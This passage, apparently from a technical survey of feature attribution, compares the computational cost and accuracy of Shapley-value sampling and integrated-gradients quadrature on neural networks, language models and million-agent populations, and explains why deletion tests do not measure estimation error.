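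Attributions computed from logits can also change when the classifier's probabilities do not. A classifier turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by making $t$ depend strongly on one corner of the network's final feature map. The altered image classifier gave exactly the same probabilities, and heatmaps computed from them did not change, but heatmaps computed from its logits were badly distorted. Heatmaps computed from log-probabilities or from the difference between two logits would not change either, because $t$ cancels. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends probabilities for integrated gradients and suggests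 log-probabilities as an alternative that deserves attention.

Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that people will use, which is the probability when estimating expected defaults and the decision when accepting or rejecting an application. This choice is best made before looking at any attributions. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) study the corresponding choice in data valuation, where the players are training examples and the payoff is a model's performance score. Applying increasing transforms to the score changed the examples' Shapley ranks but not which model one would select. They also show that someone free to choose the score can easily search for a version that favours a particular group of examples. An analyst who tries several output scales and reports one could favour a particular feature in the same way.

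## Cost, accuracy and rankings on the same models

Sampling uses model evaluations and quadrature uses gradient evaluations, so comparing the compute they need requires knowing how much compute a gradient evaluation takes relative to a model evaluation. The two methods also usually estimate different quantities, and the difference between those quantities is easy to mistake for estimation error when comparing accuracy.

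### The price of a gradient

Estimating all $n$ partial derivatives by changing one feature at a time takes $n+1$ evaluations of the network. Backpropagation, also called reverse-mode differentiation, computes them all with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass calculates the output step by step and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts at the output and calculates how sensitive the output is to each intermediate result, and finally to each input. It goes through each step once, however many features there are.

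Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. The forward pass takes one multiplication per weight, and so does the backward pass, which multiplies by the transposed matrices. A gradient with respect to the inputs therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two evaluations of the network. Training also needs derivatives with respect to the weights, which take a third multiplication per weight. Software may calculate these even when they aren't needed, so three evaluations per gradient is a cautious assumption.

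For 1,000 features, 100 random orders take 100,100 evaluations. Fifty gradients take the equivalent of about 150, so the random orders take almost 670 times as many. The table lists the evaluations needed for other numbers of features.

| Features | All subsets | One order and its reverse | 100 orders | 50 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 14 | 800 | 150 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2,100 | 150 |
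| 75 | about $4\times10^{22}$ | 150 | 7,600 | 150 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ | 2,000 | 100,100 | 150 |

With seven features or fewer, computing exact Shapley values takes less work than computing 50 gradients. If no interaction involves more than two features, one ordering of the features and its reverse also give exact Shapley values, and this takes less work than 50 gradients when there are fewer than 75 features. With 150 or more features, even a single ordering takes more work than 50 gradients.

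These counts compare the methods without matching their accuracy. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many random orders. For quadrature, it takes about ten times as many gradients if the gradient jumps along the path, and about three times as many with the midpoint rule if the gradient is smooth. The difference in computation therefore grows as the required accuracy rises. For large inputs, quadrature takes less computation even when it converges slowly. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one, so a single order takes about eight times as much computation as 2,048 gradients.

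Gradients need more memory than evaluations because each layer's results have to be kept for the backward pass, while an evaluation can discard them once the next layer has used them. Fewer inputs therefore fit in a batch. Recalculating some results instead of storing them saves memory but adds up to one more forward pass, so a gradient takes about four times as much computation as an evaluation instead of three. Both methods can run in large batches, since the subsets and the points on the path are known in advance. If a processor can hold 100 inputs for evaluation but only 25 for gradients, evaluating 100 orders of 1,000 features takes 1,001 batches and computing 50 gradients takes two.

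Sampling can take less computation than gradient quadrature when a model has many outputs to explain. Each evaluation of an image classifier returns the scores for all its classes, so one set of random orders can explain every class, whereas backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each class. If a forward pass counts as one evaluation and a backward pass as two, explaining 1,000 classes with 50 quadrature points takes $50\times(1+2\times1000)=100{,}050$ evaluations, almost the same as sampling 100 orders of 1,000 features. Most users want to explain only one or two classes, and gradients keep their advantage there.

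### When sampling is preferable

Sampling is preferable for estimating Shapley values on most models, because extra gradients only bring the estimate closer to the Aumann-Shapley value. Sampling is the only option when the software returns outputs but no gradients, as with many commercial language models, or when the model has no useful gradient. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes sampling methods as simple and general but computationally demanding, and gradient-based methods as efficient but limited to differentiable models. Its gradient-based examples are DeepSHAP and a variant of it, which approximate Shapley values by passing contributions back through a network's layers.

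Gradient-based methods can usually be run on a neural network trained on zeros and ones, because it will usually accept 0.5 as well, although Chen and colleagues say that these methods, unlike Shapley explanations, cannot handle discrete features. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, ran integrated gradients this way on a house-price network in which all but two inputs were binary. They considered more principled ways of handling the binary inputs but chose this one because it was faster. The resulting attributions depend on inputs that cannot occur.

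Grouping features makes sampling practical by reducing the computation it needs, as when Mitchell and colleagues divided images into 256 tiles. With integrated gradients, a tile's attribution is the sum of its pixels' attributions. Shapley sampling instead treats each tile as a single player, and the tile's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of the values its pixels would have received as separate players. Part of the reduction in computation therefore comes from estimating a different quantity.

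### A million users as features

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two approaches on populations of agents, treating each agent as a feature. The agents are simulated people or, in the largest test, 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. Both approaches divide an indicator for the whole population among the agents.

Each Bluesky user $i$ has three numbers, $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$, which are the logarithms (after adding one) of the user's followers, posts on a topic and replies received. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the population averages, the main indicator is

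$$\text{heat}=\log(1+ABC).$$

The baseline sets all the numbers to zero, and the Aumann-Shapley value fades all users in together.

The study tested whether analyses of small groups credit the right people. For one technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the attribution in the full population. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, the same tier received 48%. According to the study, most of this shift comes from who is in the sample. The study also proves that a single rescaling factor always reconciles the two sets of shares when the indicator is an average of separate contributions, but not always for other indicators. The sampled users' ranking barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 1.000 between the small-sample and full-population attributions.

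#### The synthetic tests

The study checked accuracy on artificial functions with known Aumann-Shapley values. It compared a 30-point midpoint rule with 200 random orders and averaged the results over five datasets.

| Function | Mean absolute error, 30 gradients | Mean absolute error, 200 orders | Kendall's tau for the top five, 200 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | about $10^{-13}$ | about $10^{-13}$ | 1.00 |
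| Quadratic with interactions | about $3\times10^{-16}$ | 0.0117 | 1.00 |
| Softplus of a sum | 0.000004 | 0.0068 | 0.96 |

The additive function has no interactions, so one order would have been enough. In the quadratic function, every interaction is a product of two agents' terms, so the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values coincide and 0.0117 is entirely sampling noise. Both methods could have been exact with much less work. The gradient changes linearly along the path, so evaluating it at the midpoint gives the exact integral, and one order with its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The test shows the inefficiency of independent orders more than any limit on sampling.

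The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values differ on the softplus function $\ln(1+e^{0.35s})/0.35$, where $s$ is a weighted sum over all agents. The error of 0.0068 is measured against the Aumann-Shapley value, so it reflects both sampling noise and the difference between the two values. For two agents who contribute 1 and 3 to $s$, the exact values are as follows.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
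| Shapley value | 0.6580 | 1.9914 |
| Aumann-Shapley value | 0.6623 | 1.9870 |

A sampler with no noise would have an error of 0.0043 here. The study's tests used at least ten agents, so we can't infer from this what share of the 0.0068 is noise. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten agents, which takes 1,024 evaluations, would separate the noise from the rest of the error.

Softplus is an increasing function, applied here to a sum, so both rules put the agents in the same signed order, as they do for a logistic regression. If the top five are the agents with the highest signed attributions, the tau is 0.96 rather than 1 only because of noise.

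#### The runtimes

The study's most striking figures are the running times on heat, measured on an ordinary Apple M4 processor.

| Agents | Aumann-Shapley, closed form | 1,000 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 ms | 0.086 s |
| 10,000 | 0.07 ms | 8.8 s |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 ms | 930 s |

The 9 milliseconds for a million agents involve no gradients or quadrature. The integral for heat has a closed form,

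$$\phi_i=\frac13\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}+\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}+\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)\log(1+ABC),$$

so the program only has to add up three columns and divide. Each factor in the product $ABC$ gets a third of the credit, and the users share it in proportion to their numbers. The comparison is between a formula for one particular function and a method that works for any function.

Quadrature would still have clearly outperformed sampling on heat. With 10,000 agents, the midpoint rule took 0.18 milliseconds for 30 points and had a relative error of 0.011%. Even if that timing covers one day of data and the 8.8 seconds for sampling cover all 14 days, quadrature was over 3,000 times faster.

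Sampling was also less accurate than the midpoint rule. When $ABC$ is small, a user's marginal contribution grows roughly with the square of the fraction of users already present. Its average over 1,000 independent orders then has a standard error of about 3% of the true value, and matching the midpoint rule's 0.011% would take tens of millions of orders. Independent orders are a poor choice here because almost all the noise comes from each user's position, which can be controlled. For example, the same random order can be started from evenly spaced places, so that every user appears early, late and in between.

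With a million users, the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley attributions nearly coincide because each user is a tiny part of the population. This is the setting of the limit theorem Neyman states, and it makes the comparison of estimators fairer than it would be with ten users.

A neural network gives a better idea of how long quadrature takes at full scale. The study trained one to imitate a transformed version of heat and attributed its output to all 1,671,587 users in 16.7 seconds, on different hardware. The default of 30 evenly spaced points left a completeness gap of 39% because the gradient changed sharply near the baseline. Using 120 points concentrated near the baseline reduced the gap to 0.29%, and the attributions correlated above 0.9999 with those from 240 points. The correlation is the more informative check because errors can cancel out in the completeness gap.

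There is no sampling time for this network, and the 930 seconds for heat are a poor guide to it. A thousand orders of a million users involve a billion evaluations, so each evaluation for heat took less than a microsecond. That is far too short to average over a million users again, so the code must update running totals as each user joins. If it had to rerun the network from scratch each time, and an evaluation took a third as long as one gradient (about 0.05 seconds), a single order would take about 21 hours.

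#### Agreement on rankings

The study also compared rankings in two small simulations with agents driven by language models, using sampled Shapley values as the reference. The second overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of agents in both top-ten lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Simulation | Agents | Method | Kendall's tau | Top-10 Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | Aumann-Shapley | 0.80 | 1.00 |
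| Economy | 10 | Leave-one-out | 0.80 | – |
| Social network | 20 | Aumann-Shapley | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Social network | 20 | Leave-one-out | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The top-ten lists for the economy overlap perfectly because it has only ten agents. A tau of 0.80 means that about 10% of the 45 pairs are reversed. These reversals could come from noise in the reference, the difference between targets, or both. With 20 agents, two random top-ten lists would have a Jaccard index of about a third, so 0.98 does show agreement. But leave-one-out, which only measures how much the indicator changes when one agent is removed, has almost the same tau in both simulations. These rankings are easy to recover and give little evidence about which estimator is better.

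The study describes 1,000 random orders as infeasible for its third simulation, which had 1,000 agents. One robustness check replaced the straight path with one that fades in the agents one after another in random order, which amounts to permutation sampling with one order. The resulting ranking had a tau above 0.999 with the Aumann-Shapley ranking, and the top ten were identical. This suggests that a single order, or about a thousand evaluations, would have been enough to compare the rankings.

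Changing the baseline had a much larger effect. For 10,000 Bluesky users, Kendall's tau between the rankings with a zero baseline and those with a baseline taken from the first day was only 0.08.

### Comparisons on neural networks

An earlier comparison, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019), used better reference Shapley values. It tested integrated gradients, permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and several other methods on three networks, and measured how root mean squared error and Spearman's rho changed with the number of network evaluations.

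| Task | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | exact, from 262,144 evaluations per prediction |
| Patterns in DNA sequences | 200 | long sampling runs, about 45 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | long sampling runs, 6 million evaluations in about 4 hours |

Ancona and colleagues also introduced Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). For a given subset size, DASP treats the weighted sums in the network's first layer as normally distributed and passes their means and variances through the later layers. The difference between the average outputs with and without a feature estimates its average marginal contribution at that size. DASP repeats this for several sizes and averages the results. Ancona and colleagues counted each pass as two evaluations because it carries a variance as well as a mean.

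DASP came closer to the Shapley values than the other biased methods, even when it used only a few subset sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations to become more accurate than DASP. KernelSHAP did worse than permutation sampling on the digits, so reusing every output does not guarantee a smaller error for the same number of evaluations.

Ancona and colleagues describe gradient-based methods as "fast but coarse" approximations to Shapley values. This is a fair description of integrated gradients when used for that purpose, but not of quadrature, because the measured error includes the difference between Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values. They also call their long sampling runs faithful because sampling is unbiased, but short runs are unbiased too. The long runs are a good reference only to the extent that they have converged.

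### Comparisons on language models

Many recent comparisons on language models have no exact attributions to check against. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares integrated gradients with a version of KernelSHAP on a text classifier, but practical constraints limited KernelSHAP mostly to qualitative analysis.

Comparisons that calculate reference values usually involve few features. *llmSHAP* (2025) attributes the responses of GPT-4.1 mini to between 4 and 10 parts of a prompt. The model is available only through an API, so gradients were unavailable. The paper uses running time as the budget and measures accuracy by cosine similarity to the standard Shapley values, which compares the directions of two lists of attributions. High cosine similarity does not guarantee the right ranking. The lists $(10,2,1)$ and $(10,1,2)$ have a cosine similarity of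 0.99 but a Spearman's rho of only 0.5.

*MaxShapley* (2025) measures rankings directly. Its method divides credit for an answer among the sources that a search system gives to a language model. The paper compares rankings with those from the full Shapley calculation, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and measures computation by the number of tokens processed. Tokens are a better unit than evaluations here because a call with fewer sources takes less computation. With GPT-4.1 nano, KernelSHAP needed 7 to 9 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach the same tau on two datasets, and 4 times as many on a third. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because a language model scores the sources' contributions once, and every subset's value is calculated from those scores. This changes the value function, so the remaining disagreement with the reference is not just sampling noise.

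Tests of integrated gradients on language models often leave the quadrature error unmeasured. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used 20 evenly spaced points and found that integrated gradients gave early tokens too much influence, which hid the word that decided the prediction. It traced this to large gradients near the baseline, where the inputs are unlike real text, and concluded that integrated gradients performs poorly for language models. This conclusion may be right, but evenly spaced points are also least reliable where large gradients change quickly. In the million-user network, 30 evenly spaced points left a gap of 39% for a similar reason. Repeating the test with more points near the baseline would show whether the problem lies in the exact attributions or in their estimates.

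*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the measured effects of editing tokens, using Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Including every token lowered the correlation, probably because most tokens had attributions near zero, where noise matters more. But even exact attributions need not match the effects of edits. In the running example, removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 1.0 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 1.2, yet the exact integrated gradients rank feature 1 first.

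### Why deletion tests do not measure estimation error

When exact values are unavailable, researchers often use deletion tests. A deletion test replaces features with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records the output after each step. A faster fall in the output gives a better score. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a faster rise is better. The usual summary is the area under the curve of outputs.

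These tests use only the ranking, so estimates with large errors get a perfect score if their order is right. They also use only one sequence of subsets, whereas the Shapley value averages over all such sequences. Hama and colleagues prove that ranking by exact Shapley values need not give the best score. The three-feature model $G$ from the discussion of output scales is an example. Its Shapley values are 1, 1.5 and 3.5, so the correct order of the features is 3, 2, 1.

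| Order | Outputs as features are inserted | Outputs as features are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (correct) | 0, 3, 4, 6 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 6, 2, 2, 0 |

The insertion test gives the better score to the wrong order, while the deletion test gives it to the correct one. Hama and colleagues show, however, that for an increasing function of an additive model, such as a logistic regression, ordering features by Shapley value or by integrated gradients gives the best score.

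In experiments on house prices and particle physics, KernelSHAP had the best scores overall, and integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster. These scores are useful to someone who wants a ranking that does well on these tests, but they do not show how far either method was from its exact values, or whether the small difference in scores came from noise, quadrature error or the choice of target. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients on the language model BERT with similar tests, so its results have the same limits.

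Deletion scores can also be too coarse to detect ranking errors. In the social-network simulation from the million-agent study, Aumann-Shapley values, sampled Shapley values and leave-one-out all scored 0.153, even though their rankings differed.

Integrated gradients can score well in one setting and badly in another. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports low scores for it on both tests, averaged over 2,000 ImageNet images. *AttributionLab* (2023) builds networks whose relevant pixels are known by design, and there integrated gradients was among the best methods. Insertion and deletion scores also gave much the same ranking of methods as comparison with the known answers, which is good evidence that these tests can identify methods that find the relevant pixels. But a perfect score in that experiment only required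 all pixels with value 1 to rank above all pixels with value 0, so the test could not detect errors in the order within each group.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that deletion, insertion, stability and localization measure different properties, which makes it hard to rank explanation methods by a single number. A better deletion score does not show that an estimate is closer to its target. In the running example, the left rule with three gradients wrongly ranks feature 2 first, and deleting the features in that order gives outputs of 1.2, 0 and 0. A fourth gradient corrects the ranking, but the outputs become 1.2, 0.2 and 0, which is a worse deletion score.
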